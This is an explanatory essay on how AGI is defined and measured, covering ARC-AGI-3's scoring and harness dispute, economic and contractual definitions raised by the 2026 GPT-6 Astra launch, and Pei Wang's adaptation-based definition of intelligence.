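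Chollet's organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, suspects that some of this progress came from training models on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of these puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or its colour code. The model was evidently already familiar with the puzzles. This doesn't prove that it solved them from memory, but it shows that keeping a test's answers secret doesn't ensure that the test is new to a model.

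ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces puzzles with 135 small games. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid, and the player acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To check that two games differ enough, the designers ask whether a single program that plays both could be less than half as long as two separate programs. Chollet had suggested in 2019 that an interactive test would measure intelligence more directly than his grid puzzles did.

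The games still capture only some of the definition.

| Part of the definition | How ARC-AGI-3 treats it |
|---|---|
| Scope | Covers only turn-based grid games that need no language or cultural knowledge |
| Generalisation difficulty | Keeps the scored games secret and makes them unlike the public ones, but gives no figure for the difficulty |
| Priors | Limits what a player needs to know, but does not measure what a player does know |
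| Experience | Counts actions in the game, but not what a system saw in training |

The last omission, prior experience, is the largest. A person who has never seen a similar game gets the same score as a model trained on thousands of them if both finish in the same number of moves. By Chollet's definition, the person would be far more intelligent.

### What counts as 100 per cent

The score for a level compares the number of actions a person needed with the number the AI needed:

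level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

If the human figure is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 per cent. One that takes 100 would score 1 per cent, but in practice it gets nothing, because official testers stop a system once it has used five times the human number. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels count for more, and the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the total.

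The human baseline has changed since the launch. At first it was set by the second-best of ten people, and the score for a level could not exceed 100 per cent, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. In April the foundation switched to the median person and raised the limit for a level to 115 per cent, though the score for a whole game still cannot exceed 100. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, under the old rules, a lucky early choice could decide who set the baseline, and a player who beat it by a wide margin on most levels could still finish below 100 per cent because of one poor level. In both cases the foundation was objecting that the score failed to measure efficiency, so it did not treat score and efficiency as the same thing.

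The median includes only people who completed the level. In one public game, 2 of 14 people finished the last level, so the slower of those two sets the standard. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two people solved each one. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. A typical person would therefore score well below 100 per cent. OpenAI put the average tester's score on the public games at 48 per cent.

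momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the headline contrast between humans at 100 per cent and AI below 1 per cent "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a metric that would produce it. The charge is too strong, because models in March could hardly get past the opening levels and would have done badly on almost any metric. But the contrast did compare each model's average with a standard that most individual people would miss.

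### From under 1 per cent to 100 in eight months

Every leading model scored below 1 per cent in March. Under the revised scoring, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5 per cent. The foundation also records each game, which helps to show why a model failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on a false theory of what clicking did. That level happened to be forgiving, but the theory failed on the next one, and the model kept using it and never recovered. Counting completed levels would have wrongly recorded the first as a success at learning.

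| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | | 100% |

Opus 5 again raised the question of whether a model's skill came from training on similar tasks. Unlike earlier models, it was still in development after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a check by Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in an unusual way, it scored below the older model. Ning thought this was consistent with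 training on that genre of game. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one weak result could be an isolated lapse and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Ning agreed that there was some broader gain, but measuring how much of the improvement was general would require results on more kinds of unfamiliar task.

Astra did far better in September. In its more action-efficient run, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a comparison with the "median tested human", but the median again covers only people who completed the level. The foundation had expected people to remain more action-efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays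 about as efficiently as a person. Astra invented a compact notation for its notes, such as "retract10 to2", to record what each object did and which moves should come next.

Although Astra was efficient in the number of moves it made, its runs cost roughly $315 to $905 a game, depending on the settings. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

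Other companies soon caught up. The foundation's results for November list Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent. The results page gives only one figure for each model, and GPT-6's is the higher one, so the page does not show how the newest models do with the standard harness. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 Astra needed OpenAI's own setup to get its perfect score. Faisal also reports the results of the foundation's annual contest, announced on 4 December. The best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56 per cent, and the best on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24 per cent a year earlier. Both entries can run offline.

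### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory and tools. At first the foundation refused to use any special harness for official scores, because a harness is another way to give a model skill. It did not want to measure the human intelligence that had gone into the software. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness around Opus 4.6 after seeing three of the games. On a variant of one game it raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another the score stayed at 0.

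OpenAI objected that the plain setup was not neutral either. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move in a game. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

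OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised earlier text instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average person scored 48 per cent on the same games, so Sol was much closer to human performance than its first score had suggested. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the foundation's own tests of Astra later showed the same effect.

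In September the foundation reported both kinds of result for Astra. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With a "Provider Adapter", which preserves hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent. Even with reasoning set to "none", the adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. Preserving hidden reasoning can therefore hardly explain the whole improvement, and the way the adapter handles long conversations probably matters too.

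Astra's two best scores differ by 37 points even though the model was the same, so each score measures a combination of model and software. The foundation argues for keeping the standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike and because a future AGI should be able to win with only its own notes. The adapter instead measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it.

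Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system because companies often do not disclose how their products work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and users could not predict the product's behaviour from a result for the bare model. They add that the human brain is also made of interacting parts. They admit it is awkward that a model then becomes more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. To address this, they propose giving the people in the comparison the same tools.

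That remedy favours the adapter in this case, because the people who played the games had no calculator or notepad but did keep their memory between moves. Chollet's formal definition also supports the adapter, since it says an intelligent system includes a stored state and a rule for updating it after each piece of feedback. A harness that discards part of that state changes the system under test. The Duke harness is different because its designers put strategies into it after studying some of the games, and those strategies count as priors. As long as the adapter contains nothing about the games, 99.9 per cent is the better evidence of how efficiently Astra learns them. The 62.7 per cent figure shows how well Astra copes when it has to rely on notes.

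The foundation and OpenAI disagreed about which setup was a fairer test of the model's ability to learn, so both assumed that this ability was distinct from the score.

### Moving the goalposts

ARC Prize counts a system as an AGI if it can learn anything people can, just as efficiently. After Astra's result, ARC Prize repeated that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025) had made the same point about the earlier tests. This position is consistent only because ARC Prize's definition covers far more than 135 games can sample.

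Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, a chorus of critics replied, "that's not thinking". To sceptics, the ARC tests can look like an organised version of this response. The foundation presents a test as exposing the gap between people and machines, then replaces it with a harder one when machines pass it.

In 2019, Chollet replied to McCorduck that such critics had a point about chess programs, because the intelligence lay in the researchers who built them. The foundation can also point out that it announced its plans in advance. In January 2025, its founders wrote that future versions of ARC-AGI would aim to shrink the gap between what is easy for people and hard for AI "towards zero" (ARC Prize, 2025).

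The scores support this reply. In November 2026 Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, had scores of 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. If each new test were only a more annoying version of the last, a model that did well on one should do fairly well on the next. Some of the difference may come from the harness and the harsher scoring, but exploring an unknown game clearly requires something that grid puzzles do not.

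The foundation has been less careful when scores were low. Semafor reported its launch claim under the headline "AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives". In April the foundation wrote "We do not yet have AGI" and called its data on human players "the receipt". It can consistently treat failure as proof that a system is not an AGI while denying that success proves it is one. Chollet holds that any true AGI would eventually solve the games, which makes solving them necessary but not sufficient for AGI. But failure is evidence against a system only if the system itself caused it, and OpenAI's experiment showed that a good part of Sol's failure came from the harness.

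The foundation's plans for the next test are also harder to defend by its own definition. It is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities and uses them to improve itself further. The earlier tests used tasks that untrained people could solve within minutes, so a machine's failure revealed a gap between it and ordinary human learning. Most people have never made an important innovation, and nobody has redesigned their own brain, so a machine could fail both new tests and still learn everything a person can, just as fast.

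## Economic definitions and the 2026 dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Test designers have to guess which abilities matter, while employers show which ones matter to them by paying for them. OpenAI's 2018 charter bases its definition of AGI on paid work, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president said that he personally thought the company had reached AGI, but he did not say whether he was using the charter's definition.

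### What speaks for the charter's definition

The definition concerns whether machines could do people's jobs, the consequence of AGI that people most often hope for or fear. People can also check it, at least roughly, because, as Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* puts it, the definition "pointed at payroll". A job is also harder to prepare for than an exam. A bookkeeper, for example, has to cope with missing receipts, new tax rules and muddled instructions from clients, and no exam can cover all of that.

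Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* identifies two conditions in the charter's definition. A system must be good at many kinds of work, which excludes a chess program, and it must do the work without someone directing every step. The charter gives no figure for how autonomous a "highly autonomous" system must be, and the answer depends on how many failures an employer can tolerate. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), Astra can work alone for 12 hours at a required success rate of 50 per cent, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent.

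The closest OpenAI has come to testing the definition is GDPval, which it published in September 2025. GDPval sets tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output (EconoTimes, 2026). Each task is a single assignment, whereas a job goes on for months and early mistakes cause problems later. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco. It fell behind with the rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. A system could do well on single assignments and still run a shop this badly.

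### How the verdict can change while the system stays the same

Suppose a country spends $60 billion a year on desk work and $40 billion on manual work. A system outperforms people at all the desk work but can do none of the manual work. If economic value is measured by what people pay, the system outperforms people at 60 per cent of economically valuable work, so it is an AGI. Its owners then offer its services cheaply, and the price of desk work falls by half. Desk work is now worth $30 billion out of $70 billion, or 43 per cent, so the system is no longer an AGI. Its abilities have not changed, and the price fell only because it was so good at the work.

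Laws can have the same effect. If a country allows only licensed lawyers to draft contracts, their fees stay higher and legal work makes up a larger share of the economy than it would without the rule. A law might also forbid machines to draft contracts. The charter does not say whether a system can outperform people at work it is not allowed to do. Morris and colleagues would say it can, because they count what a system could do if people let it.

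Whether a machine can do a job also depends on how the work is divided. An office manager might keep the diary, order supplies and calm angry visitors. A machine that is very bad with visitors cannot do this job. If the firm hires a receptionist to deal with them, the same machine may outperform people at the rest of the manager's work.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. The definition also favours productivity over care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. A parent who brings up a child at home, for example, does unpaid work that requires a great deal of intelligence.

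A defender of the definition could always value work at 2018 wages. Later wage changes would then not affect the verdict, but the choice of 2018 would have no basis in intelligence. In a country where nearly everyone farms, good farm machinery might meet the definition. The charter also uses the plural "systems", so a company could satisfy its literal wording with a thousand specialised machines, each able to do only its own job.

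The definition can still be useful to OpenAI, since a company that wants to plan for the economic effects of its technology has good reason to define a threshold by those effects. But as a theory of general intelligence, it does not meet the requirement that verdicts should not depend on arbitrary choices, and people who have never heard of the system often make those choices.

### AGI as a term in a contract

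Microsoft and OpenAI had a more exact definition. Tech Trenches, citing press reports, says their 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. OpenAI was sharing revenue with Microsoft, and the payments would have ended once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI.

A profit threshold suits a contract because accountants can argue over it using figures. But it is an odd measure of intelligence, because profit also depends on electricity prices, the number of competitors and the price the owner sets. If two companies built identical systems and started a price war, both systems might miss the threshold, even though either would have met it without competition.

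On 27 April 2026 the two companies amended the agreement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived. When a reporter asked Brockman about this in September, he said the contract no longer had a trigger and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The charter's definition of AGI remains in force.

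Others have also avoided defining the term. According to Drew's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*, AGI was always present in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission but was not discussed directly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended Astra's launch briefing on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He thought people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI. But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*) and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. Earlier in the year, he had said OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. OpenAI's launch posts listed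 benchmark results and did not mention AGI.

Brockman came closest to saying what he meant by AGI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The interviewer suggested that an AGI might have to learn continuously, which today's models do mainly by writing things down. Brockman replied that where a system stored memories, in its internal numbers or on a scratchpad, was a detail, and that the real question was whether it behaved like something that could learn and adapt to its user. This is a reasonable behavioural criterion, but he did not say how much learning would be enough. He added that OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

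On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, without qualification, that "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia's financial interest does not make the claim false but helps explain who made it.

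Huang had already said in March that AGI was here. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. He did not give a more demanding definition in September. If he was still using the one from March, AGI had by his own account arrived at least six months earlier, before Astra.

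The AGI Society observed that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web interpreted Brockman as using another OpenAI phrase, "generally smarter than humans", but this does not set a threshold either. Johnson asks which humans the phrase refers to, what the system has to be smarter at, and which tools it may use.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and of a company taking over a scientific question by decree.

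### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed since Turing. Its list includes the imitation game, psychometric tests, the coffee and robot student tests, and computer scientist Nils Nilsson's test of whether a machine can do people's paid jobs. It also includes the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to produce something its designers cannot explain from how they built it. Other entries are Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, the ARC puzzles, the levels of Morris and colleagues, and measurements of how long an AI can work unaided. Some entries have little to do with text, such as learning Atari games, controlling robots in unfamiliar surroundings, making scientific discoveries in a laboratory, and driving with fewer crashes than people.

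The society had direct results for Astra on some of this. ARC Prize had independently tested it on ARC-AGI-3, where its score depended heavily on the harness. OpenAI had published its own results, mostly on newer tests of mathematics and computer work. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of lifelike office work, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which required it to automate multi-step processes.

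Other abilities had no direct test. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the comparison distinguishes direct results, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which the society found no comparable evidence. It concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify calling Astra an AGI. This is a weaker claim than saying that Astra is not an AGI, because a missing test result does not show that Astra lacks the ability.

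The distinction between Astra and its predecessors matters because a newer model is usually better, but not necessarily at everything. For example, GPT-4o did poorly against the much older ELIZA in the imitation game.

The society applied the same rule to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a more capable internal model than Astra. The proof is therefore not evidence of Astra's abilities, although it is evidence of what OpenAI can build. Under the same rule, the San Francisco shop can't be counted against Astra, because Huxiu does not say that Astra was the AI that ran it.

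Any definition that requires *general* intelligence needs a rule like this. If one model proves theorems, another drives and a third writes contracts, their owner has three specialists. It is hard to say where one system ends, because language models can now call on other programs to make up for their weaknesses. If Astra could pass hard problems to the internal model, the two together would have the abilities of both. Testers can fairly credit such a combination with everything it does, as long as they say what they tested and do not later attribute the result to Astra alone.

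### Five definitions applied to one model

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have the least demanding definition of AGI. They argued in 2023 that it had already arrived, and Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, still thinks so. As Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Developers train such a model only to predict the next word, but to predict well in any text, it has to learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar. People can then ask it to do things that aren't on any fixed list.

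In people, language is separate from other abilities, so someone who loses speech through brain damage may still be able to play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks that language models have no such division, and that mastering language gives them access to everything else. Unlike the charter, his account offers an explanation of why a single kind of training produces so many abilities.

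It still needs a standard for how well a system must do a task to count as doing it at all. A program that answers "yes" to every question accepts an unlimited range of questions and gets some right, but nobody would call it general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set this standard low, and Morris and colleagues set it higher, so the two sides disagree less about generality than about how much competence it requires.

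Marcus prefers a harder criterion. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made a bet about ten very different tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2027. They would regard success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, on the day of Astra's release, that as far as he knew no AI had yet done any of the ten, and that he would like to see whether Astra could make progress on them.

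Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence. It also accuses Marcus of changing his standard, because he had helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. The bet is older than that definition, so Marcus did not devise the tasks to exclude Astra. But if most people would fail the tasks, a system's failure is not evidence that it lacks general intelligence. Marcus and Brundage's rule avoids this problem as long as they count success as evidence of general intelligence and do not count failure as evidence against it.

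Forrester itself considers Astra an early form of "competent" AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. Its analysts admit that the learning lasts only for a session and that the collaboration is unreliable. Morris and colleagues define their Competent level differently, by comparing a system with skilled adults.

| Definition or criterion | Does Astra meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes | It can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, as earlier language models could |
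| OpenAI's charter | Untested | OpenAI published no GDPval result at the launch, and its other tests cover only part of paid work |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Untested | Nobody had reported trying it on the ten tasks when it came out |
| Competent level (Morris and colleagues) | Untested | Nobody has an agreed list of tasks on which to compare it with skilled adults |
| Learning efficiency (ARC Prize) | Untested | It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, but the definition covers everything that people can learn |

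The definitions differ, but their results in the table are consistent, because "untested" is compatible with either answer. The table therefore does not support Huxiu's claim that incompatible definitions produce contradictory results for the same model. Only the definition with the least demanding requirements gives a definite result, and that result would have been the same for models three years older.

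Some researchers expect the answer on learning efficiency to be no. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people after reading far less. He counts the text used to train a model, which ARC-AGI-3 leaves out.

### Relativity from the physics of 1911

The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis had suggested a test in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so the training data would not contain the answer unless someone included a later text by mistake.

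Success would be very strong evidence of original thought. But Hassabis uses "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and success would not show that the system could also keep accounts or understand a joke. Failure would be hard to interpret, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory despite being generally intelligent. There is also much less text from before 1911 than a modern model learns from, so the system might do badly because it had too little training text.

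Astra cannot take the test, because it has already learned modern physics. Someone would have to train another model in the same way on the old texts. The result would be evidence about the training method, and only indirectly about Astra.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Two people who disagree about whether a system is AGI can each describe, without using that term, what they expect the system to do. If they still disagree, their dispute is about the facts, and a test could in principle settle it.

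Several of the disputed claims about Astra pass this check, because further testing could prove them wrong. Marcus suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and wrote that nobody yet knew how robustly it could model unfamiliar environments. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra could not. Ben Goertzel, who had been using the model, told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, but faster.

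If Walsh finds a trivial task that Astra cannot do, whether Astra counts as an AGI will still depend on the definition. Legg's criterion for minimal AGI would disqualify it, because a single typical human task that a system cannot do is enough to fail it. Agüera y Arcas could accept the same result and still call Astra an AGI, because he never required it to do everything a child can do.

Johnson does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition or measure by which to judge. She says AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She is right that a high benchmark score cannot by itself show that a system has crossed into a new category. But if the term has no stable meaning, denying that Astra is AGI is as hard to justify as claiming that it is, and the consistent course is to ask people what they mean by the term before agreeing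 or disagreeing with them.

Huxiu draws the bolder conclusion that the disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived, because the dispute would disappear if a system had crossed the threshold. This would be plausible if everyone had the same threshold in mind, but people with different thresholds can keep disagreeing at least until a system passes the highest of them.

At the end of October, EconoTimes noted that OpenAI's announcement of Astra had included no GDPval score. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and its launch charts included an internal second version of GDPval, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. This is the kind of evidence needed to apply the charter's definition, but it concerns a later model, and OpenAI both designed and ran the test. The same review found that the new model could solve extremely hard problems but had great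 difficulty working out what its user wanted, and that most user reactions were negative. An employee with those strengths and weaknesses might be brilliant in one job and unemployable in another, so whether the model meets the charter's "most" would again depend on which jobs the economy contains.

The September dispute over Astra was still unsettled in December. Agüera y Arcas dates the arrival of AGI to the first large language models, while Legg, in his late-November forecast, treats even minimal AGI as still to come. They could agree on the results of every test run on Astra and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because Agüera y Arcas is talking about breadth and Legg about matching people at everything they typically do.

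## Wang's definition by how a system works

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, looks at how a system copes with what it does not know, whereas breadth and likeness to people concern what a system can do. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) proposed defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, a program could outperform people at many tasks and still have no intelligence. In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a special issue of commentaries on the proposal, and some commentators thought the definition excluded too much.

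### Too little knowledge and too little time

Wang began with the difference between a mind and a conventional program. To solve a problem by computation, a programmer specifies the right output for every valid input, then finds and implements an algorithm that produces it. People often have to act when nobody has specified the right output, when they don't know a method, or when the method would take too long. They still manage reasonably well, and Wang thinks this ability is what we mean by intelligence.

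A new hotel receptionist works under all the conditions in the definition. Receptionists are what Wang calls *finite*: they have limited attention and memory, so they must choose how to use them and what to forget. They work in *real time*, because the phone may ring while a guest is checking in, and a late answer may be worthless. The job is also *open* to requests of any kind. If a guest asks for a vet who treats parrots, the receptionist has to find an answer even though nobody planned for the question. The next guest who asks gets help in seconds, because the receptionist has *adapted*. Some of the work, such as handing over a key, needs no intelligence, but Wang's conditions apply to the whole situation, not to every task.

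Wang uses "adaptation" to mean learning from one's own experience within one's lifetime, which excludes the evolution of a species. An attempt counts as adaptation even if it fails. Ringing the same number was still adaptive even if the vet had retired since the first call, given what the receptionist knew.

Wang says the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which we call instinct in animals and computation in machines. A fixed program is often better than an intelligent one when nothing changes, because it is simpler and faster. Neither is useful in complete chaos. Intelligence is an advantage when things change, but slowly enough that past experience still helps.

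AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, learns but does not meet this definition, because it has unlimited computing power and never has to choose what to think about. Wang objects that people do not usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility.

Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, restated Wang's definition to separate intelligence from general intelligence. Xu requires an intelligent system to adapt with *limited* resources. This is weaker than Wang's condition that resources be *insufficient*, since a chess program's limited memory may still be enough for chess. Under Xu's condition, a neural network in training qualifies as intelligent and even a microbe might, but a calculator does not. General intelligence also requires an open environment, where the problems have no fixed boundary and future experience may contradict what the system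 has learned. Limited resources will be insufficient in such an environment, and Xu considers this definition of general intelligence almost equivalent to Wang's.

Xu also requires an AGI to follow "certain principles", but leaves them unspecified because researchers disagree about them. Some would list reasoning and planning, while Morris and colleagues, who define AGI by capabilities rather than processes, would list none. Leaving the principles open makes the definition easy to agree on, but people who accept it can still disagree about whether a given system is an AGI.

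### Two programs with the same score

Suppose two programs answer visitors' questions at a museum. One stays the same, and the other learns from corrections. Then the museum rearranges its galleries.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Monday | Tuesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Learning program | 90 | 60 | 84 |

A test that lasts all week can distinguish the programs, unlike a test on Monday alone. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends the longer kind of test, which psychologists call dynamic testing. If S(t) is a system's score at time t, intelligence corresponds to S′(t), the rate at which the score changes with experience. The learning program gained 24 points in three days, a rate of 8 points a day, while the fixed program's rate was zero. In ordinary machine learning, the rate is positive at first and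 falls to zero when training ends. Wang expects the rate to stay roughly constant in a system that never stops adapting.

A rate of improvement, like a score, describes behaviour. Wang's formal account of the definition also leaves out the system's internal states. It compares people and machines by the rule that maps all their experience to all their actions, which is essentially what Legg and Hutter call a policy.

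The word "insufficient" is the mechanistic part of the definition. A third museum program could work like Block's machine, with a stored reply for every possible rearrangement and correction. It would match the learning program's scores on any test, however long. But its knowledge would never be insufficient, because it would have every answer from the start. Wang's definition therefore excludes it, whereas Legg and Hutter's does not.

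Nobody could build such a program for the world outside the museum. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, points out that even an hour's walk through a city involves too many interacting variables for anyone to work out every case in advance. A long test full of surprises should therefore usually show whether a real machine learns, although the internal condition still matters to the definition of intelligence.

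Xu makes the internal condition explicit. To adapt, a system must tend to perform better by some measure when its environment is fairly stable, and its internal state must change "towards certain directions". But Xu does not say which directions. Block's machine also changes its state as it tracks its place in a conversation, so this condition excludes very little until someone specifies the directions.

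### Can anyone measure it?

Wang accepts that no single test can settle how intelligent a system is, because any choice of problems favours some systems. A robot with unfamiliar sensors might be highly intelligent yet fail every problem designed for people. For this reason, Wang considers the ARC puzzles too dependent on vision, although his definition overlaps with Chollet's, which also concerns learning skills. He expects comparisons to rank only some pairs of systems.

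The rate of improvement also depends on how the tester scores it, and two reasonable methods can rank the same programs in opposite orders. Suppose one program improves from 10 to 30 per cent correct in a week, and another from 90 to 99 per cent. The first gained more percentage points, 20 against 9, but the second eliminated a larger share of its errors, 90 per cent against 22.

The rate also doesn't quite match the definition, because S′(t) measures success, while Wang wrote in 2019 that the attempt to adapt counts even if it fails. If the museum rearranged its galleries every night, a program could learn sensibly all day and never raise its score. A tester would have to look at both the results and what the program did with its corrections.

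Wang's own system, NARS, is a reasoning program that revises its beliefs as evidence comes in and divides its time among competing tasks. He even says that researchers cannot in principle compare NARS with systems whose makers had a very different idea of intelligence. But a definition of intelligence should apply to a machine whatever its makers were trying to do, just as a substance can be an acid even if the chemist was trying to make soap. It should therefore apply to a chess program, even though the program's designers were not trying to build anything like NARS.

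### Is the definition too narrow?

In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) accepts Wang's proposal as "a" definition of AI but not "the" definition, and warns against using a narrow definition to decide which research counts as AI. Wang had already conceded that no working definition is the correct one, though he maintains that some are better than others. Stone also finds Wang's definition inexact, because readers need two and a half pages of explanation to understand it.

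Thórisson calls Wang's definition the most important definition of intelligence so far, but he agrees that "adaptation" is too vague, since even sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. He would add that someone, or the system itself, must be able to impose arbitrary constraints on the adaptation, such as doing the dishes before noon or without breaking any. This would exclude sand and evolution, which cannot follow such instructions.

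Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely lacks what it needs. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the sun, polarised light on cloudy days, and tracking their own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" is brilliant at one thing and helpless at everything else, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but cannot reliably get dressed. Crosby and Shevlin want success at complex tasks to count for more.

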